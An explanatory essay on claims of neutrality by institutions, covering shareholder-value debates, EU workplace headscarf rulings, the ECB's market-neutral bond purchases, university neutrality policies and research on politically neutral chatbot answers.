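3. An executive who gives up profit for a social aim spends other people's money. It comes from the shareholders if returns fall, from customers if prices rise, and from employees if wages fall.
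4. If these people would have spent the money in the same way, the executive is only acting as their agent. If not, he has in effect taxed them and decided how to use the tax.
5. Taxing people and spending the proceeds are jobs for a government that answers to voters.

Friedman's examples include an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation and one who hires the long-term unemployed instead of better-qualified applicants. He had no objection to a shopkeeper who gives up her own profits in these ways, but he objected to shareholders who campaign for social causes because they try to make other shareholders contribute against their will.

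This argument rests on the values of consent and democratic control. Friedman admired markets because, ideally, nobody has to take part in an exchange unless they benefit from it, whereas people who lose a vote must conform. But an executive who follows his advice can still be neutral between social causes. She doesn't decide whether the shareholders' money should go to fighting poverty or saving forests, and each shareholder can give their dividends to the cause they prefer.

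The executive's neutrality doesn't extend to people outside the exchange. A woman who breathes smoke from a nearby factory hasn't agreed to it. Friedman would leave her protection to the law, but if the law permits the smoke, the owners' preference for money over clean air harms her. He also required executives to respect "ethical custom", and an executive has to judge how that custom applies.

### Hart and Zingales on shareholders' values

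Friedman's second premise, about what owners want, may be false. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) point out that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or fair-trade coffee. A shareholder who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution may want her company to do so too.

Friedman could reply that the company should earn the money and let its shareholders spend it on the environment. Hart and Zingales accept this when the good deed is separate from the business, because a shareholder can give to charity just as effectively as a company can. But avoiding harm is often cheaper than repairing it, and some harm can't be repaired. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, which gunmen use in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about such shootings may achieve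 more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to gun control.

Suppose a factory can use a dirty process that earns $150 and does $60 of damage to other people, or a clean one that earns $100 and does none. Preventing the damage costs $50 in lost profit, and suppose repairing it would cost $60. Shareholders who chose the dirty process and paid for the repairs would have $90 left, which is $10 less than the clean process earns.

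Five people own equal shares, so each receives $30 from the dirty process or $20 from the clean one. Hart and Zingales assume that a shareholder who votes feels responsible for her share of the damage, here $12, and gives it a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 she ignores harm to strangers, and at λ = 1 she counts it as much as her own money. She votes for the clean process if

20 > 30 − 12λ,

which means that λ must be greater than 5/6. If the five have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 1, the clean process wins by three votes to two. A manager who chose the dirty process because "shareholders want profit" would be overruling most of them.

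If the clean process earned only $90, a shareholder would need a λ greater than 1 to vote for it, so nobody would. Choosing it would be like giving $60 to charity, which the shareholders could do for themselves. Friedman's conclusion is therefore correct in this special case.

The two shareholders who lost the vote are each $10 poorer, and Friedman would say that the other three had taxed them. Whether that is fair depends partly on what they knew when they invested. If they knew that shareholders would vote and expected the clean process to win, they would have paid a price based on $100 of profit, so they lost nothing they had paid for. If the majority introduced voting later, the two have a stronger complaint. The people who would have suffered the $60 of damage had no vote in either case, and their protection depended on three shareholders caring about them.

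A company can also end up pursuing profit in a way that most of its shareholders would vote against. Suppose the clean factory has thousands of small shareholders. A bidder offers $120 for the whole company and announces that, once in control, he will buy out anyone who refused at a price that values the company at $110. No single sale is likely to decide the outcome, so even people who would vote for the clean process sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty one. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", though they note that American law and companies' own defences have made such bids rare. None of the shareholders had the choice between a clean factory and a dirty one, so their sales do not show that they preferred pollution.

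Most people now own shares through funds, whose managers can impose values on them. Households held 80% of publicly traded American shares when Friedman wrote and 27% by 2017. A fund manager who votes for environmental proposals without asking the investors may be doing what Friedman complained of, but so may one who votes for profit without asking. Hart and Zingales recommend polling investors, and think a vote is essential in compulsory pension schemes, whose members can't take their money elsewhere. They admit that shareholders may disagree so widely that profit is the best practical goal. Profit would then be a compromise, and choosing it wouldn't show that every shareholder wants it.

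### Dress codes at work

Samira Achbita was a receptionist in Belgium for the security company G4S. When she said she wanted to start wearing a headscarf, the company told her this would break an unwritten rule against visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. It then put the rule in writing and dismissed her, as New Law Journal's *G4S headscarf ban ruled lawful* (2017) reported.

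EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, treating someone worse because of her religion, from indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts followers of some religion at a particular disadvantage. According to a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-157/15 / Judgment* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the G4S rule was not direct discrimination. It could be indirect discrimination unless the company had a legitimate aim and used appropriate and necessary means. The court accepted an employer's wish to look neutral to customers as a legitimate aim in principle, because it is part of the freedom to conduct a business.

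The court asked more of employers in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *IX v WABE eV and MH Müller Handels GmbH v MJ* (2021), which dealt with two German cases. WABE, an association that runs nurseries for about 3,500 children, had suspended a carer who refused to take off her headscarf. It had also made another employee remove a cross. The judges ruled that wanting to be neutral is not enough to justify a rule that burdens one religion more than others. The employer must show three things:

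- It has a genuine need for the rule. Relevant evidence includes customers' legitimate wishes, such as parents' wishes about their children's upbringing, and the harm the business would suffer without the rule.
- It applies the rule consistently and systematically.
- The ban goes no further than is strictly necessary to avoid that harm.

Müller, a chain of drugstores, had told an employee not to wear "conspicuous, large-sized" signs of belief. The court judged this partial ban more strictly than a complete one. A ban on large signs mainly affects people whose beliefs require one, such as a head covering, so it may be direct discrimination, which an employer cannot justify by a wish for neutrality. The judges also reasoned that if the aim is for staff to show no beliefs, even a small sign defeats it.

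An employer can therefore make its rule easier to defend by banning more signs. If Müller extends its ban to small crosses, a Catholic cashier can no longer wear hers, and her Muslim colleague still can't wear her headscarf. The court could instead have achieved equality by requiring employers who allow small signs to allow large ones too.

The court uses more than one standard of neutrality. It tests for direct discrimination by asking whether the rule itself distinguishes between beliefs, and for indirect discrimination by looking at the rule's effects. In WABE's case, it accepted that the rule affected almost exclusively Muslim women, but it allows the employer's aim to justify such effects. It never requires the rule to hinder each religion equally, as Patten's neutrality of treatment would. The judges called the effect on people whose faith prescribes certain clothing a "particular inconvenience",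 which understates the difficulty of having to choose between a religious duty and a job.

Erica Howard makes this objection in Verfassungsblog's *Headscarves and the Wrong Balance* (2025), arguing that the court never properly examined what the bans meant for the women concerned and gave too much weight to business freedom. She adds that customers who want "neutral" staff may simply be prejudiced. The court had ruled in another case that a customer's wish not to deal with a woman in a headscarf doesn't count as an occupational requirement. Yet the same wish may help to justify a general rule if the company can show that it would lose business without one.

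The legal scholar Ronan McCrea defends the court because he thinks judges should be cautious while religion in Europe is changing so quickly. Martijn van den Brink replies in Verfassungsblog's *When Caution is Justified* (2026) that caution makes sense for public employers, whose rules may come from a national tradition about religion and the state. A private company has no such tradition to protect, and even France and Belgium thought the G4S rule went too far. This is a good answer in Achbita's case, since a visitor signing in at reception has little reason to mind what the receptionist believes. WABE had a stronger argument, because small children spend all day with their carers and may copy them.

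EU law allows national courts to demand more, and German courts do. In January 2026, the Federal Labour Court upheld compensation for a Muslim woman whom a company had rejected for a job screening passengers at Hamburg Airport. Her application photograph showed her in a headscarf. The company argued that religious symbols could raise tensions at checkpoints. According to von Stechow's *German Federal Labor Court Strengthens Religious Freedom Protections for Airport Security Personnel*, the judges dismissed this as speculation because the company had no evidence that headscarves had ever caused more conflict there.

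### Buying bonds in proportion to the market

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, started buying corporate bonds in 2016. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. When a central bank buys bonds, their prices rise and companies can borrow more cheaply, which the ECB hoped would bring inflation back up towards its target of just under 2%. The ECB had to decide which companies' bonds to buy.

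The ECB followed a principle of "market neutrality" when it bought bonds. It used a benchmark that "reflects proportionally the market value of eligible bonds", so a company with 2% of the eligible bonds would account for about 2% of the purchases. According to OMFIF (2021), a think tank on central banking, the purpose was to avoid distorting the relative prices of bonds.

There is some evidence that this worked. The central bank economists de Haes, Hudepohl and Kakes found that buying a particular bond did not significantly change its price, though they contrast this with purchases of close substitutes. But a policy can leave the relative prices of eligible bonds unchanged and still favour companies that issue them over companies that don't.

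Suppose service companies earn 60% of an economy's profits but issue only 20% of its bonds, while heavy industry earns the other 40% of profits and issues 80% of the bonds. A central bank that buys bonds in proportion to the market would put 80% of its money into heavy industry, while one that follows each sector's share of profits would put in 40%. Whether either portfolio is neutral or biased depends on which of these baselines is used to judge it.

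The ECB had a similar problem. Sini Matikainen, Emanuele Campiglio and Dimitri Zenghelis estimated in 2017 that about 62% of its corporate purchases were in manufacturing and in electricity and gas production. These sectors produced about 59% of the euro area's greenhouse gas emissions but only 18% of its economic output. In a 2021 speech, Isabel Schnabel, a member of the bank's Executive Board, discussed a later comparison of the ECB's holdings with the euro area's "market portfolio", which researchers measured by the income that capital earns in each sector. Services made up over 60% of that portfolio, but the ECB's holdings leaned towards sectors with high emissions. Schnabel said the reason seems to be that large companies in those sectors issue bonds differently from companies elsewhere.

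The ECB's rules added to the bias. *The Myth of Market Neutrality* (van 't Klooster and Fontan, 2020) notes that the bank required high credit ratings, which are easier to get for companies with expensive equipment or oil reserves to borrow against. Shell and Total benefited, while no European renewable energy company qualified. Small businesses rarely issue bonds. The ECB also bought Volkswagen's bonds after the company's emissions scandal, although two other European public banks had excluded the company.

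Van 't Klooster and Fontan call market neutrality a myth because a market already reflects political choices, so a central bank that copies the market exactly still supports those choices. They also doubt that the ECB needed to buy corporate bonds to control inflation. The ECB had limited how much of any government's debt it would buy, and buying corporate bonds let it maintain its total purchases within those limits. It also wanted companies to rely less on banks for loans. These may be good reasons, but they go beyond price stability, and voters had not approved them. Van 't Klooster and Fontan want legislatures to have a larger role in deciding what central banks buy.

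### The case for a narrow mandate

Governments made central banks independent because politicians are tempted to create money before elections. Defenders compare politicians to Ulysses, and central bankers to the crew he had tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Central bankers have one measurable goal, stable prices, so the public can judge whether they have achieved it, and elected governments decide who gains and who loses.

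If central bankers reward green companies, they lose this justification. Someone will ask why they don't also reward companies that pay their workers well or build weapons for Ukraine, and an unelected board would have to answer. The ECB said that such policies were up to political decision-makers in the first instance. This objection is similar to Friedman's complaint about executives who tax without a vote, but it is more serious for central banks because people can't easily stop using their country's currency.

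However, a narrow mandate doesn't determine which baseline the bank should use. The bank could avoid choosing a favourite industry by copying the bond market, copying the whole economy or buying no corporate bonds. The argument may even support the last option, since a bank that buys only government bonds doesn't have to choose between companies. The ECB's mandate is also broader than the comparison with Ulysses suggests. Once price stability is secure, the bank must support the EU's general economic policies, and the treaties require all EU policies to take environmental protection into account.

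The Swiss National Bank combines a largely neutral investment strategy with ethical limits. It buys shares in proportion to their weight in an index, but excludes companies that make internationally banned weapons, seriously violate human rights or systematically cause severe environmental damage. Even so, van 't Klooster and Fontan cite an estimate that 26% of its shares were in carbon-intensive sectors.

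### The ECB's change of policy

In October 2020, ECB president Christine Lagarde asked whether market neutrality should remain the guiding principle when markets fail (Colesanti Senni and Monnin, *Central Bank Market Neutrality is a Myth*, 2020). In *From market neutrality to market efficiency* (2021), Schnabel discussed market efficiency as an alternative. If bond prices understate the risks of climate change, a central bank that buys bonds in proportion to the market repeats that error.

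From October 2022, the ECB reinvested more of the money from maturing bonds in companies with better climate performance, according to Natixis' *ECB's avenues to intensify climate action in quest "of punch"*. It could defend this as financial prudence, based on the factual claim that tighter climate laws may lower the price of polluters' bonds and cause losses for a bank that holds too many. But Schnabel later judged the bank's measures against a political goal, the Paris agreement, saying that they were "still falling short of the Paris objectives", as Funds Europe reported. The EU treaties give the ECB some authority to pursue that goal, but it can no longer say that it leaves the direction of investment entirely to the market.

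The new policy soon applied to few purchases, because the ECB wound down its reinvestments and ended them after 2024. The carbon intensity of its portfolio, which measures companies' emissions relative to their revenue, fell. Favouring greener companies accounted for only about 26% of the fall through 2024, and most of the rest came from companies cutting their own emissions, according to ESG Today's *ECB Sets Goal to Reduce Emissions of €331 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio*. The ECB has since set a goal of reducing the portfolio's emissions by 7% a year. Without new purchases in 2026, meeting that goal depends largely on what the companies do and which bonds mature first. The bank also planned to introduce a "climate factor" in the second half of 2026, which would let it lend less against corporate bonds exposed to the shift away from fossil fuels.

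### Who chose the baseline

Each of these claims to neutrality is accurate about whatever the institution keeps constant, but somebody had to decide what that would be.

| Claim | What the institution keeps constant | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| "We only pursue profit" | The goal of making money within the law | Legislators who wrote property and company law, and owners who want profit |
| "Nobody may show their beliefs" | The same dress rule for all staff | The employer, often with customers in mind |
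| "We buy in proportion to the market" | Each company's share of eligible bonds | The ECB, which set the eligibility rules, and companies that had already borrowed |

Those choices impose values only on people who bear the burdens without having accepted them. A shareholder who bought into a company that promised to maximise profit has accepted that goal, but the factory's neighbour hasn't. A carer who knew about a dress code when she took the job has accepted it only in a weak sense, because she may have had no other offer. The carer at WABE had worked there for four years before it issued its written rules.

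People who use the euro never chose the ECB's eligibility rules and can't sell their stake in the bank. Their governments agreed to the bank's mandate, but it doesn't specify how to choose between an oil company and a wind farm. Members of the European Parliament can at least ask the bank for its reasons, and they questioned it about carbon-intensive companies for several years before it changed its purchases.

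## Universities and others that decline to take sides

Unlike a central bank buying company bonds, which has to choose which ones to buy, a university can decline when students ask it to condemn a war. Many universities now have written policies of declining, usually called "institutional neutrality", and defenders of these policies often cite a two-page document from the Vietnam War era.

### The Kalven Report

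In February 1967, the president of the University of Chicago asked seven professors, led by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr., to advise on the university's role in political and social action. Their *Kalven Report* (1967) said that a good university will upset people, as Socrates did, but that individual professors and students should do the upsetting. The professors described the university as "the home and sponsor of critics", not as a critic in its own right.

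Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A university exists to discover, improve and spread knowledge.
2. It can do this only if its members are free to dissent.
3. Its members form a community for teaching and research, and for nothing else.
4. If the university takes a position on a public issue, it censures the members who disagree.
5. So it should not take such positions, even by majority vote.

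The fourth premise is the doubtful one. A chemist whose university officially supports a carbon tax can still attack the tax in print, and nobody has punished her. Saha replies in *Institutional neutrality is about freedom, not fear or indifference* that junior academics depend on the university hierarchy for promotion and could hardly avoid feeling some pressure. This is plausible for a lecturer on a short contract, but less so for a professor with a permanent job.

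Direct evidence of this pressure is harder to find. *Institutional Neutrality* (2026), a report by the campaign group Alumni For Free Speech (AFFS), cites the case of Jo Phoenix, a professor with gender-critical beliefs (roughly, that sex is biological and cannot change). In 2024 an employment tribunal found the Open University liable for harassing and discriminating against her, and described the university as "fearful" of seeming to support her. AFFS thinks neutrality would have made this much less likely. But the tribunal was judging how the university and its staff treated Phoenix, which a rule about official statements might not have changed.

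The committee openly based neutrality on a value, "respect for free inquiry". Like the referee's commitment to fair play, this value is compatible with taking no side in a dispute over, say, gun control. But the committee wanted the university to fight back when somebody threatened free inquiry itself. Chicago had already done so in 1958, when it opposed a federal rule that made students disclaim subversive beliefs before they could get a government loan. The university was not neutral about that rule, and the committee did not claim that it was.

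### How far the idea has spread

Only eight colleges in the United States and Canada had official neutrality policies before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, according to Reason. By the end of 2024 at least 148 did, enrolling about 2.6 million students, according to Heterodox Academy's *Institutional Statement Neutrality Database*. Heterodox Academy had itself joined two other groups in urging colleges to adopt such policies. Wiens (2026), in *Neutrality not the same as impartiality*, puts the number of American adopters since 2023 at more than 160. The College Fix pointed out, when the list stood at 157, that this was a small share of the country's 2,600 or so four-year colleges.

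In Britain, AFFS searched the published policies of 175 universities and found a formal commitment at 32 (18.3%). Among the 24 research universities of the Russell Group, the number with a commitment rose from three to seven between January 2024 and January 2026. AFFS infers that adoption is growing quickly everywhere, but it has no earlier figure for the other universities.

Some of these commitments are loose. York St John University will not "normally" take a position. Bristol's trustees can agree to make an exception. Falmouth allows itself to speak when necessary for its "mission, vision, and values", which could cover almost anything.

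Whether a university is neutral can also depend on when it adopted its policy. Moody (2026), in *Colleges Using Institutional Neutrality to Suppress Speech*, notes that many American institutions adopted theirs after the protests of spring 2024, when students were demanding statements about Gaza. Suppose a university condemned the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and became neutral in 2024. It then treats supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians alike, since neither group gets a statement. But a Palestinian student may compare herself with a Ukrainian classmate, who did get one. Whether the university has treated her neutrally depends on which comparison is right.

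### Neutrality by law

On 19 November 2026, Alberta's legislature voted 44 to 16 for Bill 38, which makes neutrality policies compulsory. *Canadian universities face US-style restrictions on political statements* (Percival, 2026) reports that the province sets minimum requirements for these policies, and that the minister can review them and order changes. According to the Government of Alberta's *Common sense on campus* (2026), the requirement covers official statements on social and political issues outside an institution's mandate, and does not limit what staff or students may lawfully say. The minister, Myles McDougall, cited the Kalven Report in defending the law, and said universities could still criticise the government over funding and other matters that affect their academic work.

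David Robinson, who heads the Canadian Association of University Teachers, told Percival that such laws have in practice given governments an excuse to crack down on "politically inconvenient speech". Parkland Institute's *Bill 38* accuses the government of imposing its own ideology while calling it neutrality. Alberta's law is milder than one that Ohio passed in 2025. The Ohio law names climate policy, immigration and abortion among the controversial subjects and lets legislators cut the funding of universities that disobey, while Bill 38 contains no express financial penalty.

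Even so, the law fits badly with the report that McDougall cited, because Kalven's committee wanted universities to be independent of political pressure. Suppose Alberta restricts wind farms, and a university with a large department of energy engineering wants to object. People could disagree about whether wind farms fall within its mandate, and the minister who can rewrite its policy belongs to the government it wants to criticise. A university could accept this objection to letting a minister enforce neutrality and still choose to be neutral. The law changes little for the University of Calgary, which chose a neutrality policy for itself in 2025, but a college that thinks it has a duty to speak must now follow a judgement it rejects.

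### Restrictions on student speech

Officials have also used neutrality to restrict student speech. Moody describes three American cases from 2026. Shortly before students at Cape Fear Community College opened a modern version of the Greek tragedy *The Bacchae*, administrators demanded that they remove protest slogans from the set, including the anti-Trump slogan "No Kings". The University of Utah told a student to change an Earth Day flier that mentioned the disproportionate effects of climate change. Pensacola State College allegedly censored a student magazine with articles about LGBTQ+ people. In each case, officials cited institutional neutrality or a state law.

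An audience is unlikely to take the slogans in a play for the college's own opinion, though the best defence of the officials is that it might, because the college paid for the production. Nobody thinks a college that stages *The Bacchae*, in which women tear a king to pieces, is recommending this. Laura Beltz of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, one of the groups that had urged colleges to become neutral, told Moody that the whole point is for the institution to keep quiet so that students and professors can have the debate.

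Bangor University in Wales used its neutrality as a reason not to intervene in a student society's decision. The society had refused to host two speakers from the political party Reform UK, and senior figures in the party threatened to cut off the university's public funding. Bangor replied that societies' views are their own and that the university "remains politically neutral".

### Calls to drop the idea

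A King's College debate in November 2026 included a call for universities to give up the "mythology" of neutrality. Times Higher Education's *Drop ‘mythology’ of institutional neutrality, universities told* (2026) reports that sector leaders conceded that it had become hard to separate themselves from geopolitics, though they still wanted open debate on campus. Wiens objected in the same week that universities were adopting neutrality under pressure from politicians. Earlier that year, Schwartz-Leeper (2026), in *UK universities must resist call for ‘institutional neutrality’*, argued that forcing neutrality on universities would stifle academic freedom.

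Defenders make fairly modest claims in reply. Scott Beardsley, president of the University of Virginia, says neutrality does not weaken his university's commitment to free speech, according to Times Higher Education's *UVA president* (2026). His predecessor lost the job amid political attacks on diversity programmes, so critics may suspect that his position is partly due to caution. Saha grants that neutrality cannot guarantee free debate by itself.

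The point about geopolitics does not show that a vice-chancellor must have an official opinion on every war. A university may depend on students from China and research grants from the European Union and still say nothing about either government. But its silence doesn't mean that it has no effect on them. Heterodox Academy calls the policy "statement neutrality", which is accurate because the name covers only what a university says.

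### Investments and partners

When Kalven's committee met, draft boards could use a student's class rank to decide whether to let him finish his degree before military service. The university could help the boards choose soldiers by sending them the ranks, or hinder them by refusing. It also owned flats, so it could not avoid having a policy on choosing tenants, and in 1962 students had staged a sit-in against racial segregation in its housing.

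The committee therefore made a second exception, for what a university does with its property, funds, honours and memberships. It kept a strong presumption against using these to promote social or political values, but allowed that in exceptional cases an activity might conflict so badly with "paramount social values" that the university should reconsider it. One member, the economist George Stigler, disagreed and wanted the university to manage its property "with honor" but never to use it to foster moral or political values. His rule is stricter but hardly easier to apply. Most people would say an honourable landlord does not turn away black tenants, and a university that forbids its agents to turn them away is fostering a moral value.

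Chicago students later asked the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in Sudan, to pressure the government responsible for the genocide in Darfur. Jamie Kalven, the chairman's son, wrote that his father's report had become the framework for that debate too.

The case for selling depends on how a sale would affect the companies. If other investors would buy the shares at the same price, the companies lose nothing and the sale is mainly a way to condemn them, so the committee's argument against official statements applies to it too. But if a sale would really hurt the companies, keeping the shares spares them that harm, and the university can't claim that its investments have no effect on the dispute. It can still say truthfully that it holds the shares only for the income, but that won't satisfy a student who thinks nobody should earn an income from genocide.

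AFFS's model policy lets a neutral university state a position on its own financial decisions, so it can at least explain them. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK universities publicly embrace 'political neutrality'* (2026) wanted neutral universities to be open about their investments and donors as well. That seems fair, since critics cannot test a university's claim to neutrality without knowing where its money goes.

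Partnerships raise the same problem. The University of Birmingham promises not to affiliate with organisations that would commit it to a particular view on contested issues. This rules out joining a campaign but not signing a research contract with an arms manufacturer, which wants the work of the university's engineers and doesn't ask the university to take a position.

### How people judge those who stay out

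A university that says nothing cannot control what others infer from its silence. *When and Why “Staying out of It” Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) reports eleven experiments, with 4,383 participants, on how people judge someone who declines to take sides.

In the first study, 301 people read about a public figure, such as a judge asked about abortion, who said that he could not take a side. Some read that his audience was mostly liberal, and others that it was mostly conservative. They then guessed his real opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). The average guess was 1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative. His words were the same in both cases, but participants assumed that he secretly disagreed with his audience.

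This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose 80% of the judges in a liberal town agree with their audience and 20% disagree. Those who agree have little to fear, so only a tenth of them decline to answer, while six tenths of those who disagree decline. The judges who decline are then made up of

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 who agree and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 who disagree,

so 60% of them disagree with the audience, three times the share among judges as a whole.

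Participants also disliked it when people withheld their opinions. In another experiment, 401 people read about a businessman thinking of running for office who was asked whether football players should be free to kneel during the national anthem. Participants who shared his audience's view rated his trustworthiness at 3.25 out of 7 if they read that he declined to answer, and 5.01 if they read that he openly disagreed with them.

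Two experiments used real money. In one, 600 Americans stated their view on gun ownership, learned how a partner had responded, and then played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Of the participants, 90.1% cooperated with a partner who agreed with them, 72.7% with one who disagreed and 70.5% with one who declined to say. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. But when 402 other people had to choose between someone who disagreed with them and someone who had declined to say, 61.2% chose the person who disagreed.

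Silver and Shaw then tested whether giving a reason helps. They asked 548 people to imagine a new acquaintance joining a conversation about gun control among friends who mostly share the participant's view.

| The acquaintance's reply | How far participants assumed disagreement (−3 to 3) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly disagrees | 1.52 | 5.29 |
| Declines without giving a reason | 0.81 | 4.46 |
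| Declines because she avoids politics with friends | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| Declines because both sides have good arguments | 0.27 | 4.97 |
| Declines because she doesn't know enough | 0.23 | 5.04 |

A university with a neutrality policy most resembles the woman who avoids politics with friends. Participants trusted her a little more when she cited that rule than when she gave no reason, but they suspected her of disagreeing almost as much. Claiming ignorance worked better, but it made her seem much less competent, so a university would probably not want to try it.

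These results may not carry over to institutions. The people who declined in these experiments were all individuals, and most were fictional. Silver and Shaw also found that staying out backfires only when it looks strategic. An acquaintance could invent her rule on the spot, but a university can point to a policy it published years ago and has followed even when speaking would have been popular. If all the judges in the liberal town had to keep quiet, 20% of the silent judges would disagree, the same share as before anyone asked, so observers would learn nothing from their silence. A university gets much less protection from a policy it adopts during a crisis.

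Later research is consistent with Silver and Shaw's findings. The University of Virginia's *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* describes eleven further studies in which people judged someone who claimed to be neutral about as immoral as someone who held the opposing view.

### Chatbots

People also ask chatbots political questions. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) cite Kalven's committee as a precedent for wanting neutral answers, but argue that no AI system can be fully neutral. They write that being neutral itself affirms values such as tolerance, that a moderate view is still a view, and that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Chatbots also learn from biased text and biased human ratings.

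The point about tolerance shows only that neutrality rests on values, whereas Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. A chatbot that sets out the cases for and against a carbon tax is not recommending a moderate carbon tax. Fisher and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. They take from Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they suggest eight ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting every reasonable view, and labelling biased answers. Each has a drawback. Refusing to answer, for example, might keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

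In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) test neutrality by asking people on opposite sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer. They first discard any answer if there is another that one side likes more and the other side likes no less. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

The researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 divisive American issues and generated eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary replies of five AI models, two argued for one side, and one was a "balanced" reply with a short paragraph for each side. Then 7,434 Americans each rated four answers, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

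The conservative side gave the balanced reply an average approval of 0.68, and the liberal side gave it 0.69. The gap was equally small for ordinary replies from the model Grok, but they scored only 0.60 and 0.61, so both sides preferred the balanced reply. Liberals approved of the other four models' ordinary replies more than conservatives did. The balanced reply ranked as the most neutral answer on 60% of the issues. People gave about 0.75 to replies that argued for their own side, so balance lowered their approval by less than a tenth on average, though by far more among conservatives on abortion.

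This makes one kind of neutrality measurable, at least among Americans. But both sides might approve of an answer that misleads them equally, and the method leaves out anyone whose view fits neither side. The method also rests on a value, since the researchers want a source of information that both sides can trust. Some participants did not want balance. One who received the balanced reply on school vouchers complained that there were "not two sides of this coin" and saw the second paragraph as a concession to people who are wrong.
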